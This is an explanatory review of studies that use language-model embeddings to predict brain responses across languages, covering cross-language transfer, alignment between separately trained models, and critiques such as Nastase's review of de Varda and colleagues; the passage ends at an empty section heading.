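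The full study, *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025), added multilingual models and languages that the readers did not know well. Its results were more favourable. The fine-tuned models better predicted about 70 percent of the voxels in areas that respond to meaning, where the short paper had found no change. Monolingual models tested in the language they had not been fine-tuned on improved on 8 of 9 English and 6 of 7 Chinese tasks, and multilingual models improved on all 16. For German, French and Spanish, the count was two out of three. These counts do not show how large the gains were.

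For the monolingual models, the counts in the other language are as high as in the fine-tuning language (7 of 9 and 6 of 7). This would be expected if the brain data taught the models something general about meaning, but also if a little extra training of almost any kind helped slightly. To test between these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned models on brain data from people who were not bilingual. The models trained on bilingual data did better on 6 of 7 tasks, and the researchers conclude that the gains come from bilingual brain data specifically. The result points that way, but a fair coin would give six or more heads in seven tosses about 6 percent of the time. The two sets of recordings also came from different people, who may have differed in data quality as well as in language.

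A more direct control is to train on the same brain data in shuffled order. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, did this with recordings of people reading English. They trained one set of models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. A second set had the same training with the recordings shuffled, so that any harm from the training itself would show up in both. On a benchmark of more than 200 language datasets, the first set did worse than the second. The difference was significant for BERT and a small Llama model, and just missed significance for GPT-2 on one of the two sets of recordings ($p = 0.055$). A third set, trained to predict the brain better, improved in every area of language in the benchmark. Shuffling the bilingual recordings in the same way would show how much of the gain in Negi's models comes from the brain data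 and how much from the training itself.

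## One story heard in English, Chinese and French

Experiments on bilinguals leave open whether people who grew up with different languages represent meaning in the same way. Zada and colleagues tested this on the Little Prince recordings, whose listeners were native speakers of English, Chinese or French, though many of the Chinese and French listeners had probably learned some English at school. They first compared the embeddings that separately trained language models give to the same sentence in each language. They then fitted encoding models to speakers of one language and tested them on speakers of the other two. They present the results together as evidence that models and brains both arrive at a shared space of meanings, but the second result could hold even if the first did not.

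### Three models trained apart

The three unilingual BERTs have the same design and learned the same task, but they share no parameters and learned from texts that differ in more than language. According to the Bavarian State Library's *French Europeana BERT*, the description published with the French model, the model's 63 gigabytes of training text come mainly from the 18th to the 20th century. That probably makes it harder for the French model to match the others, so using it is unlikely to have exaggerated the similarity.

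To get the embeddings, Zada and colleagues gave each model one sentence at a time, preceded by as much of the earlier text as would fit. BERT uses context on both sides of a word, so each embedding also reflects later words in the sentence, which the listener had not yet heard. The researchers averaged the words of each of the 1,649 matched sentences. They then learned a Procrustes rotation on half of the sentences. If $A$ now holds the Chinese embeddings of the other half, $B$ the English ones and $R$ the rotation, the similarity is

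$$\frac{1}{768}\sum_{j=1}^{768} \mathrm{corr}\big((AR)_j,\; B_j\big)$$

where the subscript $j$ picks out one column. Each column is one of the 768 dimensions, and the correlation runs over sentences.

Some of this similarity does not come from what the models learned. For example, a long sentence in English tends to be long in Chinese, and a name that recurs in one version recurs in the other. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure with untrained, randomly initialized BERTs and subtracted the resulting similarity. After this subtraction, the similarity was 0.054 at the first layer, peaked at 0.154 in the later middle layers and fell to 0.116 at the last.

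These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.154 corresponds to about 2 percent of shared variance. The raw correlations are higher, because the values reported here have the baseline subtracted, but the models are still far from interchangeable.

A small average correlation over many dimensions can still identify a sentence quite well. Suppose the 768 dimensions were independent and each correlated at 0.154 across the two languages. We could compare a Chinese sentence with an English one by standardising the numbers, multiplying them dimension by dimension and averaging the products. The average would be about 0.154 for a true translation and zero, give or take $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, for an unrelated sentence. The translation would be about four standard deviations above the unrelated sentences and would usually be the best match among the 825 or so held-out candidates. Real dimensions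 are correlated with one another, so the true margin is probably smaller.

The figures may also understate the match, because the rotation was fitted to little data. Half of the sentences supply about 630,000 numbers, only about twice as many as the rotation has free parameters. The rotation will therefore partly fit noise, which lowers the score on new sentences.

### Other evidence that separate models converge

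Wu, Conneau and colleagues had already reported this finding for language models in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019). They trained BERTs separately on different languages and aligned their representations with a linear map, extending a 2013 observation that the static embeddings of different languages form similarly shaped spaces. They also cite later work that found these spaces less similar for distantly related languages.

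The most thorough test so far is by Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They used Goldfish, a family of small models that each learned from text in a single language, and compared nine languages in all 36 pairs. One of their measures is centred kernel alignment (CKA),

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}$$

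where $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' embeddings of the same sentences, with the mean of each column subtracted. It compares how alike every pair of sentences is in one model with how alike the same pair is in the other. It equals 1 if the two patterns match up to scale, and rotating either space doesn't change it, so it measures representational geometry. At the last layer the average was 0.76 for translated sentences and 0.18 when the researchers shuffled the pairing.

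Zhou and colleagues also fitted rotations, using about 4,000 sentence pairs, roughly five times as many as Zada and colleagues had. After rotation, the nearest sentence in the other language was the correct translation 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent without rotation. An unrestricted linear map came closer to the target embeddings on average but found the right sentence less often, 81.4 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this to rotations preserving angles, which the search for the nearest sentence depends on.

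Their retrieval scores peaked in layers six to eight of twelve, which agrees with the BERT study on where the match is best, although CKA hardly changed with depth. Related languages matched better, with a CKA of 0.82 for English and German and 0.81 for English and French, against 0.65 for Chinese and Hindi. Similarity also rose with the amount of training text. These similarity scores are larger than those in the BERT study, but the two are compatible because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which embeddings vary most, while the average correlation counts all 768 dimensions equally.

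Many models described as trained on one language have also seen some text in others. The Chinese BERT that Negi and colleagues used, for instance, could judge the tone of English film reviews, so it must have picked up some English. Such exposure could itself make two models more similar. Zhou and colleagues checked the training text for their main experiments and found at most 0.1 percent English in the other languages' data, which they consider too little to explain the match.

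Zhou and colleagues then tested whether one model can use another's representations. They gave the English model a prompt about the capital of one country, copied its internal vector for the country's name and rotated it. They then gave the German model a German prompt about a different country and replaced its vector for that country's name with the rotated one. In 85 percent of 870 cases, this raised the probability that the German model gave to the capital of the country in the English prompt. Copying a vector within the German model did so in 98 percent of cases, and inserting a random vector in about half. Across five target languages, the rotated vectors succeeded in 66 to 85 percent of cases. Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the prediction, but the score counts any rise in probability, however slight, so it does not show that the German model would have answered with that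 capital.

Some researchers connect this convergence to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that neural networks approach one common representation of the world as they improve. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that wider or deeper networks can get higher similarity scores simply because of their size. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry. Items that were close neighbours in one network were still close neighbours in others, but the distances between them did not match. This weakens the CKA figures more than the retrieval figures, since finding a translation depends only on neighbours. The problem affects the BERT study less because it scored the rotation on new sentences, where a match fitted to noise would fail. The safest reading is that separately trained models partly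 match in which sentences they represent as similar.

### English predictions for Chinese and French listeners

For the brain test, Zada and colleagues fitted an encoding model for each listener, using the BERT model for that listener's language. The three versions of the book are split into runs at the same points in the story, so each held-out run covers the same passage in every language. After averaging by sentence and removing confounds, the researchers correlated each listener's predictions with the average response of each of the other two groups.

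Predictions from English listeners matched the responses of Chinese and French listeners in much of the language network, including superior temporal, inferior frontal and parietal areas. They also matched in the posterior medial cortex, which is part of the default-mode network, a set of areas that are active at rest and also involved in following a story. The same held for predictions from Chinese or French listeners. In 2012, Honey and colleagues had found agreement between Russian and English listeners in largely the same areas.

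The map of scores across languages correlated at 0.974 with the map of scores within a language. This correlation measures how similar the spatial patterns of the scores are, but does not measure how much accuracy is lost when the language changes. If three voxels scored 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 within a language and half as much across languages, the two maps would still correlate at 1.

A high map correlation is also likely simply because some areas respond to a story much more reliably than others, and any reasonable predictor will score higher there. Two maps that both follow this reliability will resemble each other even if the predictions behind them differ. The correlation of 0.974 is good evidence that transfer does not shift to a different set of areas, but only the absolute scores measure how large the transfer is.

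Zada and colleagues also tested the difference between the two maps directly. Scores in the auditory cortex were lower across languages than within a language, as expected for an area that responds to speech sounds. Word embeddings can help predict these responses within a language because particular words go with particular sounds, but the same content has different sounds in another language.

They do not divide their scores by a noise ceiling. In *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) estimated ceilings for the same recordings in areas of the language network of 0.251 for English, 0.234 for Chinese and 0.243 for French. Within each language, multilingual BERT reached 0.172, 0.153 and 0.161, or about two thirds of the ceiling. These scores were computed against single listeners scan by scan, so they are not comparable with scores against group averages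 over sentences. The similar ceilings suggest that the three sets of recordings are of similar quality, so bad data in one group is unlikely to distort the comparison much.

### What the main test leaves out

This main test is prediction transfer, so the English weights are never applied to Chinese or French embeddings. The scores of English predictions on Chinese listeners would be the same even if the Chinese BERT had produced random numbers. A successful transfer is therefore no evidence that the models' embedding spaces match.

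Successful transfer between languages reveals something about the brain, because the two groups must share a response that a weighted sum of English BERT's embedding values can reproduce. This is more specific than the intersubject correlations of Honey and colleagues, but it doesn't isolate word meaning. If both groups pay closer attention during the same dramatic passages, and the embeddings of those passages have something in common, the model can learn the rise in attention from one group and predict it in the other.

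Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, regard consistency across languages as an important test of how general the match between models and brains is. But they point out that it cannot show whether the brain and the model process language by similar steps or only encode overlapping information about it. In either case, an English encoding model should work for French listeners.

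### Moving the weights to another text

In a supplementary analysis, Zada and colleagues tested weight transfer with multilingual BERT. They applied weights fitted to English listeners to the embeddings of the Chinese or French text and compared the predictions with the average responses of that language's listeners. They could score these predictions scan by scan, without averaging over sentences.

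The results closely resembled those of the main analysis, which suggests that sentence averaging did not create the effect. The resemblance also means that multilingual BERT represents the Chinese and French versions similarly enough to the English version that weights learned on one are useful for predicting brain activity with the others. As with the 0.974, however, the comparison is between brain maps, which can be similar even when accuracy differs.

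The match between the languages in this test may come from multilingual BERT's joint training rather than from anything in brains or in the structure of the world. A stricter test would be to rotate the Chinese BERT's embeddings into the English space and apply the English weights. Chen did this with static embeddings in bilingual readers, and Zada and colleagues mention it as an alternative they could have used. It would probably have been a harder test, because similarities after rotation were only 0.15 above baseline. It would also have connected the two halves of the study by testing whether the part of meaning on which separate models agree is also the part that predicts the brain.

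### Fifty-eight versions of the story

The researchers next asked whether languages closer to the listener's own are better substitutes for it. GPT-4o translated the English transcript into 55 other languages, which gave them 58 versions of the story. It translated one sentence at a time, with the previous three sentences and their translations as context, and the researchers checked samples for obvious errors such as repeated clauses. They left out Amharic and Somali because multilingual BERT was not trained on them.

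They embedded all 58 versions with multilingual BERT and computed how much each pair of languages differed. Plotted in two dimensions, the languages formed clusters that matched linguists' family tree. They then ran an input swap with these versions and measured how well the model still predicted each group's responses. For French listeners, the similarity of a language's embeddings to the French ones correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.786. For English listeners the correlation was 0.869, and for Chinese listeners it was weak.

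Some of this correlation follows from the arithmetic. Let $b$ be a voxel's French weights, $X_F$ the embeddings of the French text and $X_L$ those of a translation into language $L$. The difference between the two predictions has an upper limit:

$$\lVert X_L b - X_F b \rVert \le \lVert X_L - X_F \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert$$

A translation whose embeddings lie close to the French ones must give predictions close to the French predictions, so it will score almost as well. The researchers measured similarity by correlation, whereas the inequality uses distance, but the logic is much the same. The inequality doesn't determine how well more distant languages score, because their embeddings could differ from the French ones mainly in directions that the weights ignore, and the score would then hardly fall. The strong correlations show that this is not generally so, and that languages in multilingual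 BERT also differ in features that help predict brain activity.

The test depends on machine translation from English, which may favour English. All 55 translations start from the text that the English listeners heard. The French and Chinese listeners heard versions with their own wording, so every swapped-in text differs from theirs in phrasing as well as in language. The English listeners did show the highest correlation, but three groups are too few to attribute this to translation. Machine translations may also follow English sentence structure more closely than a native writer's text would, which would make the languages look more alike than they are.

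The choice of languages probably contributes to the weak Chinese result. Of the 58 languages, 36 are Indo-European, like English and French, but only Burmese is from the same family as Chinese. If nearly all the languages are about equally far from Chinese, distance varies little, and its correlation with the scores will be weak even if the underlying relation is the same. Embeddings and brain responses may instead be related differently for Chinese, and this design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

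The 58 languages also provide fewer than 58 independent observations, because closely related languages will have similar embeddings and similar scores. Thirteen are Balto-Slavic, including Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, whose speakers understand each other easily. Distances between languages in a model may also come from differences in subject matter. Zada and colleagues note that online texts in different languages cover different topics, for geographic and cultural reasons, and that a model may learn those differences along with the grammar.

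### Speech features

The listeners had heard speech, but so far the models had processed only transcripts. For the last analysis, Zada and colleagues used Whisper, a multilingual model that turns recorded speech into text. Its encoder processes the sound in 30-second stretches, and its decoder writes out the words, drawing on the encoder's last layer. The researchers extracted embeddings from every layer of the encoder and decoder for the three audiobooks.

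In the encoder, the embeddings of matching sentences became more similar from layer to layer, up to the last. In the decoder, the similarity peaked in the middle layers, as it had in BERT. The English and French embeddings were again more similar to each other than to the Chinese ones.

Phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words, are one thing that recordings in three languages could have in common. The three transcripts contain 63 phonemes, of which 19 occur in all three languages. For each of the 19, the researchers trained a classifier on one language to decide from a word's encoder embedding whether the word contains that sound, then tested it on the other two. They used five runs for training and four for testing, and scaled the scores so that guessing gives zero. Classifiers recognised phonemes in another language more accurately from the last encoder layer than from the first.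 Those trained on English or French did better on the other of those two languages than on Chinese.

The researchers then fitted encoding models with both kinds of embedding, using the encoder's last layer for speech and a middle decoder layer for words. They used banded ridge regression, which gives each set of features its own penalty so that neither dominates because a shared penalty suits it better. In tests across languages, the speech features predicted responses in the early auditory cortex and some prefrontal and medial areas, while the word features predicted responses in the language network and the posterior medial cortex. Speech features did better than word features in the early auditory cortex and the anterior insula, but worse in inferior frontal and temporo-parietal areas. Many language areas responded to both.

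The result in the early auditory cortex is surprising, since Honey and colleagues found agreement between languages only outside it. Shared phonemes might explain it, but to predict another group's responses sentence by sentence, the same phonemes would have to occur at the same points of the story in English and Chinese, and it is hard to see why they would. Intonation seems a likelier explanation. Narrators in any language may raise their pitch at the same lines of dialogue, and removing loudness from the recordings would not remove pitch. The researchers mention intonation and stress as possible shared features, but the classifiers tested only phonemes. The encoder's last layer may also contain some information about words, because Whisper was trained to produce text.

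Zada and colleagues caution that the match across languages is far from perfect and that their results do not support the idea of universal properties of language. They prefer the explanation that people everywhere live in similar surroundings, with families, needs and goals in common, and use language to talk about them. The data are compatible with this explanation but do not test it, because the study does not vary the surroundings the speakers live in.

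They also list reasons why the study may make languages look more alike than they are. It uses a single book, written in fairly simple language for children and young adults, and professional translators worked to preserve its meaning. The translated languages also lean towards Indo-European ones. These choices make transfer easier, so the scores probably overstate how well an English encoding model would predict brain responses to ordinary speech in a less closely related language.

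## Predicting responses in a language left out of training, across 21 languages

The Little Prince recordings cover three languages, two of them related, and all participants heard the same carefully translated book. De Varda and colleagues covered 21 languages from seven families, but with only two or three speakers of each. They posted a first preprint in early 2025, and *Nature Neuroscience* published the study on 23 November 2026. Until then, encoding models had existed for only a handful of languages, according to MIT's account of the work, *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026).

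The study builds on the 45-language recordings that the same laboratory published in 2022. Malik-Moraleda and colleagues scanned 86 people, two speakers for 41 of the languages and one for each of the other four. According to Губайловский in *Мозг кодирует смысл одинаково, независимо от языка на котором мы говорим*, they chose *Alice in Wonderland* because it is among the most translated works of fiction. To find the language areas, they compared each person's response to the story in their native language with the response to an acoustically degraded recording. They found that speakers of very different languages use much the same areas, and Fedorenko told MIT News that researchers could now ask about "potential differences between languages". But researchers first had to check whether the shared areas respond to the same things.

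### Eleven languages predict the twelfth

Study I uses existing recordings of 12 languages, including Afrikaans, Marathi, Lithuanian and Vietnamese. In these recordings, 24 people, two per language, listened to a short passage in their native language. De Varda and colleagues used one averaged time series per language for the left-hemisphere language network, and shifted it by six seconds to allow for the slow blood response. Using four delayed copies of the features, as LeBel and colleagues do, would have quadrupled the number of weights, and a short recording has hardly enough data to estimate that many.

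The embeddings came from 20 multilingual models of eight kinds. All were trained on text in many languages, and some were also trained on explicit information about how the languages correspond.

Each model faced two tests. In the within-language test, the researchers fitted a regression on part of one language's recording and scored it on the rest. In the across-language test they fitted it on eleven languages and scored it on the twelfth. If they stacked the recordings, the weights for left-out language $L$ are

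$$\hat{b}_{-L} = \arg\min_b \; \sum_{l \neq L} \lVert y_l - X_l b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert b \rVert^2$$

where $X_l$ holds the embeddings of the passage in language $l$ and $y_l$ is the averaged response of its speakers. The prediction for Vietnamese, say, is the Vietnamese embeddings multiplied by weights to which no Vietnamese text or speaker has contributed. This is weight transfer, with eleven languages in place of one on the fitting side.

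Predictions carried over to the left-out language, where they correlated with measured responses at about 0.22, averaged over the models, compared with about 0.23 within a language. Frontier's *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (2026), an entry in an index of research papers, reports these figures from the third version of the preprint. All models beat the chance baseline in both tests ($p < 0.001$), and the middle or later layers of each network gave the best predictions. *Ученые сообщили о сходстве реакции мозга на разные языки* (Венжега, 2026) gives the example of a model fitted on French speech that predicted part of the response to Vietnamese, an unrelated language that uses pitch to tell words apart.

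A correlation of 0.22 explains about 5 percent of the variance, and how good that is depends on how closely the two speakers of a language agree. If their response series correlate at 0.2, the noise-ceiling formula for two halves of a recording gives a ceiling of 0.58 for their average, and a model scoring 0.22 reaches 38 percent of it. If they correlate at only 0.05, the ceiling is 0.31 and the same score reaches 71 percent of it.

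### Which language models did best

Within a language, causal models, which predict each word from the words before it, scored best. Masked models such as BERT, which fill in gaps using the text on both sides, did worse. So did encoder-decoder models, which process a whole input before producing an output. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain responses better. *The neural architecture of language* (2021) had reported the same link between next-word prediction and brain scores in English.

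The usual measure of next-word prediction is perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PP} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower is better. Causal training, size and low perplexity tend to go together, so 20 models are too few to say which of them matters. Nastase adds in *Open reviews* that a fourth factor, such as more training data, could improve both the next-word predictions and the brain predictions.

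In the across-language test, success no longer correlated with next-word prediction but with alignment, meaning how close together a model places sentences that are translations of each other. One way to measure alignment is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. But some models give nearly all sentences similar embeddings, so even unrelated pairs score high. Ranks avoid this problem. For each sentence, one sorts the candidates in the other language by similarity and takes one divided by the position of the true translation. If the true translations of three sentences are in positions 1, 2 and 4, the values are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and their average, the mean reciprocal rank, is 0.58.

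The contrast between the two tests makes sense given how weight transfer works. A model could predict the next word very well in both French and Vietnamese while representing the two languages along unrelated directions. A regression fitted on French would then fail to predict brain responses to Vietnamese.

For the same reason, the link between alignment and transfer is mostly a property of the language models. Better-aligned models transfer better, so the embeddings probably account for part of the shortfall in the average score, and brain responses may have somewhat more in common across languages than 0.22 suggests.

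### Nine more languages and older English recordings

In Study I every group heard *Alice*, so the fitting data may have included translations of some test sentences. Study II avoids this by fitting on unrelated material.

De Varda and colleagues fitted encoding models on the Study I recordings and on each of three existing English datasets, two in which people read sentences and one in which they listened to stories. They tested all the models on new recordings of 27 people, three for each of nine languages that Study I had not included. These people listened to passages as the Study I participants had.

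Models from all of these sources predicted the new responses. A regression fitted on English speakers reading isolated sentences could therefore partly predict how Korean speakers, for example, respond to a spoken story. The two datasets differ in language, participants and material, and in whether people read or listened. Given Chen's comparison of reading and listening, transfer from one to the other is perhaps the least surprising part.

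The new languages test transfer to unrelated languages better than the left-out languages of Study I do. Each study covers four language families, and together they cover seven, so they share only one. That family must be Indo-European, which includes Russian from the new set and Afrikaans, Marathi and Lithuanian from Study I. The new set also includes Arabic, Chinese and Korean, which belong to three other families. When the researchers fitted the regression on Study I and tested it on one of these three languages, it had therefore never been fitted to data from a related language. The multilingual models themselves, however, had learned from text in many languages.

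### The argument that the shared part is meaning

Transfer shows that something recurs across languages, and de Varda and colleagues argue that it is meaning. They support this by ruling out alternatives, beginning with word length and frequency. In any language, the word for "and" is short and common and the word for "caterpillar" is longer and rarer, and language-model embeddings tend to reflect frequency. If the language network responds more strongly to rare words, a regression could learn this in eleven languages and apply it to a twelfth without any information about meaning. The researchers report that neither length nor frequency explains the transfer.

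They also tested whether transfer works better between languages with similar grammar or sounds, as it should if those shared features carried the transfer, and found no evidence that it does. This is weaker support than the result on length and frequency because the sample is small. With twelve languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If grammatical similarity really did correlate with transfer at 0.4, a test on twelve languages would miss it about three times in four. Similarity might also matter less in this design than in others, since each left-out language is predicted from a mixture of eleven, some closer to it and some further away.

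Even with all these controls, ruling out form does not quite establish that meaning explains the transfer. The measured response is a single number per scan, the average activity of the whole network, which could vary for reasons that have little to do with content. A surprising or structurally complex sentence may increase activity across the network in both Marathi and French. Embeddings carry some information about how predictable or complex a sentence is, and a multilingual model may encode it the same way for every language. The regression would then transfer by predicting the effect of sentence difficulty, which is shared across languages. Controlling for word length and frequency removes only part of this possibility, because difficulty also arises from how words are combined.

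### Nastase's objections

In a review dated 28 April 2025, Nastase found the results in the preprint's first version "compelling overall" but worried that several analysis choices might bias them in one direction.

The within-language model has an easier test because it predicts responses in the same people it was fitted on, but the across-language model has far more training data. If each passage lasts five minutes, with a scan every two seconds, and the within-language model is fitted on nine tenths of a passage, it has 135 training scans. The across-language model, fitted on the other eleven languages, has 1,650, about twelve times as many. With multilingual BERT's 768 dimensions, the within-language regression has far more weights than scans, while the across-language regression has about two scans per weight.

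The two advantages work in opposite directions, so the similar scores of 0.23 and 0.22 are hard to interpret. Changing the language may barely lower the score, or it may lower it substantially while the extra data make up for the loss. Nastase suspected that the same imbalance might explain why next-word prediction was associated with one score and alignment with the other. A fair comparison would fit the eleven-language model on a random 135 scans, and would fit the within-language model on one speaker and score it on the other. Nastase also could not tell from the first version whether the researchers had joined the eleven languages' series end to end or averaged them in some way.

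The researchers used an English localizer for everyone, arguing that a localizer works in any language the participant speaks fluently. Nastase asked whether recordings existed that would allow a localizer in each person's own language. They exist for Study I. The 2022 recordings include the comparison of intact and degraded speech in the native language, which the researchers could use to select the voxels instead.

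All 86 people in the 2022 recordings were recruited from Boston and proficient in English, according to *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, which reuses the data. Study I therefore tested bilinguals who share a language. Learning English may have made their responses more similar, and a regression fitted on English recordings may do well on a Korean speaker partly because that person also knows English. The Little Prince listeners, scanned in three countries, are better evidence on this point, though they cover fewer languages.

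De Varda and colleagues kept only people whose responses correlated positively with those of the other speakers of their language. Nastase was surprised at how many failed this criterion. Roughly a third of the pairs had negative correlations, some of them strongly negative, although both people had heard the same recording. Study I included only 24 of the 86 people in the 2022 recordings (28 percent). Negative correlations in a third of the pairs would not exclude the other 62, so other criteria must have played a part.

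Choosing participants whose recordings agree does not by itself create a match with a language model, because the choice doesn't use the model. But the scores then apply only to speakers with clean recordings, and the transfer scores would probably be lower in the full sample. Nastase is more concerned about why the other participants' recordings disagreed. Dropping those people is reasonable if the cause is noise, but a mistake in timing or in locating the network might also affect some of the people who remained.

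**A shuffled baseline.** To estimate chance, the researchers shuffled the scans of the recording and scored the shuffled version. Shuffling single scans destroys the slowness of the BOLD signal. Two slow series with nothing in common can easily drift up or down together for a while, so they produce larger chance correlations than two series that jump about from scan to scan. For two unrelated series of length $N$, the spread of chance correlations is roughly

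$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{1 + \rho_x \rho_y}{1 - \rho_x \rho_y}}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the correlations of each series with itself one scan later. With 150 scans and no slowness, the spread is 0.08. If both values of $\rho$ are 0.8, it is 0.17. A score of 0.22 in one language is then about 1.3 standard deviations above chance instead of 2.7, which makes it unremarkable.

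The objection matters less for the average over languages. If the chance correlations in the twelve languages are independent, the standard deviation of their average is 0.17 divided by the square root of 12, or 0.05, so an average score of 0.22 is more than four standard deviations above zero. The objection therefore probably doesn't undermine the main finding, but it weakens any claim about a particular language. Nastase recommended shifting the whole recording by a random amount and wrapping the end round to the beginning, which keeps its slow variation but breaks its link with the text. Nastase also asked whether the researchers had shuffled only once, which would give a single chance score.

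The researchers chose the ridge penalty by leaving out one scan at a time. Neighbouring scans resemble each other, so this can favour a penalty that is too weak for new people and new languages. Any such error would lower the transfer scores, and Nastase did not ask for a new analysis.

Contextual embeddings carry information from earlier text, so the embeddings of a test segment may contain traces of the training segment before it. The researchers checked for this leak by resetting the language model's context, and the review discusses the drop in scores that followed. The drop could mean that leaked text had inflated the original scores, or only that embeddings with less context are worse. To tell the two apart, Nastase proposed also resetting the context in the across-language test, where no text can leak between segments because the training text is in other languages. A similar drop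 in that test would mean that the lost context was useful in itself.

### What changed between the preprint and the journal

The paper's title changed twice, each time to a stronger claim. The first version's title referred to "shared brain responses". A later version was titled *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component in Brain Responses*, and the journal article has the title given in Frontier's entry. In their 2025 conference summary, de Varda and colleagues described the shared component as "plausibly related to a shared meaning space". In the retitled preprint, they wrote that it "appears to be related" to one, and in the *Nature Neuroscience* abstract they state the claim about meaning directly.

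Some of the added confidence may rest on new analyses. Венжега writes that the researchers changed the order of words in sentences, a test that de Varda and colleagues did not mention in their 2025 summary. Scrambling a sentence keeps its words but removes most of its grammar, so it separates the two more directly than comparing languages by their grammatical similarity. The test bears on what is shared across languages, the question on which the first version had the least evidence.

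The retitled preprint still covers the same 12 and 9 languages, with two or three speakers each, so the revision did not restore the excluded languages or reduce the influence of any one speaker. Settling whether English proficiency contributes to the transfer would require speakers who know no English. Equalizing the amount of training data, using native-language localizers and adding a baseline that preserves slow drift would require only new analyses of the existing recordings.

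### Why the study cannot map single voxels

Nastase had hoped to see brain maps, or at least scores for each region, and the first version had neither. One series for the whole network was probably the only reasonable choice with so little data per person. Averaging removes noise that differs from voxel to voxel. If a single voxel's recording has a reliability of 0.05, and noise is independent between voxels, the average of $k$ voxels with the same underlying signal has a reliability of

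$$\frac{k \times 0.05}{1 + (k-1) \times 0.05}$$

which is 0.84 for 100 voxels. The real gain is smaller, because breathing, heartbeat and head movement affect many voxels at once. Still, a signal that is invisible in one voxel can become measurable in the average of thousands.

Analyzing single voxels would lose that gain and require a separate test for each voxel. With 150 slow scans, the spread of chance correlations is 0.17 per voxel. Among 100,000 voxels, many would exceed 0.5 by chance, and a voxel would need a correlation of about 0.7 to be significant after correction for the number of tests. Predictions from language models do not come near that in single voxels. Chen's voxel maps, by comparison, use hours of recordings from each reader.

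Longer recordings alone would not be enough to compare languages voxel by voxel. With two speakers of Vietnamese and two of French, any difference between a Vietnamese and a French voxel map could be a difference between individuals, and two people are too few to estimate how much individuals vary. Averaging over the network hides this problem and the lack of matching voxels between brains, but it treats the network as one uniform area.

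In the first version, the encoding models predicted the right-hemisphere counterparts of the language areas about as well as the language network, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.35 respectively. De Varda and colleagues described this as a slight decrease, while Nastase considered the two figures equivalent. The left hemisphere responds more strongly to language in nearly everyone, so a nearly equal score on the right suggests that the predictable part of the signal is not specific to the left-hemisphere network. It might reflect meaning that both hemispheres process, or something more general, such as how closely people are following the story.

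Nastase also wondered whether the language network is the right place to look for transfer. In Fedorenko's own account, the network links perception and speech to knowledge held elsewhere by working out how words combine. Languages sound different, but their speakers largely share this knowledge, so one would expect transfer to be strongest outside the network, in areas concerned with broader meaning. Zada and colleagues found transfer in the posterior medial cortex, which is outside the network. Testing the idea in many languages would require separate scores for each brain region and enough speakers of each language to distinguish differences between regions from differences between individuals.

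## Training data or grammatical distance as the cause of differences between languages

A language model can predict listeners' brain responses in several languages, but more accurately in some than in others. Guo, Wu and Yiu used the Little Prince recordings to investigate why. One possible reason is that most models are trained on far more English than any other language. Another is that what a model learns from English may help less with a language whose grammar is very different. These two factors are usually correlated. In the English-trained models that Guo and colleagues studied, the correlation between a language's grammatical distance from English and its training data was 0.89.

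### Two models of the same design

Guo and colleagues put seven models through one procedure. They reduced each model's embeddings to 100 dimensions, fitted a ridge regression for every voxel in six areas of the language network, tested it on a held-out run and divided the score by the noise ceiling. Five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Main training language | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
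|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | English | .75 | .35 | .58 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | English (about 90%) | .85 | .50 | .70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese (about 55%) | .59 | .85 | .54 |
| BLOOM-7B | Many | .78 | .78 | .77 |
| XLM-R Large | Many | .83 | .82 | .81 |

The most important comparison is between LLaMA-2-7B, from Meta, and Baichuan2-7B, from the Chinese company Baichuan. Both have about 7 billion parameters in 32 layers and were trained to predict the next word. LLaMA-2 scored .35 higher on English than on Chinese listeners, and Baichuan2 scored .26 higher on Chinese than on English listeners.

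The reversal rules out explanations that concern only the listeners, because both models predict the same recordings. The scanners, narrators, translations and listeners' attention are therefore the same in both rows. If the Chinese recordings were harder to predict, Baichuan2 would have done badly on them too. The cause must lie in the models, and the main difference between these two is the language of their training text. The equal scores of the multilingual models fit this account. English does not seem to match the brain better than other languages do, and its apparent advantage comes from testing English-trained models.

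The two models are closely but not exactly matched, and they also differ in the quality of their training text and in how they split words into pieces. Guo and colleagues had only an estimate of the share of Chinese in Baichuan2's training data, so they repeated the analysis with values from 40 to 70 percent, and the results hardly changed. The larger limitation is that Baichuan2 is the only mainly Chinese model in the study, so any peculiarity it has counts as an effect of Chinese training.

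A model can also score fairly high on a language it wasn't trained on. GPT-2 was trained only on English, yet it reached .35 of the ceiling for Chinese listeners, using a Chinese text it could hardly process. Some of this probably comes from simple properties of the recording. For instance, the regression sums the embeddings of all the words heard during a scan, so its inputs reflect the pace of speech however poorly the model processes the language. If LLaMA-2 would also score about .35 without any Chinese training, its .50 on Chinese reflects less learning of Chinese than it seems to.

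### French and Chinese in LLaMA-2

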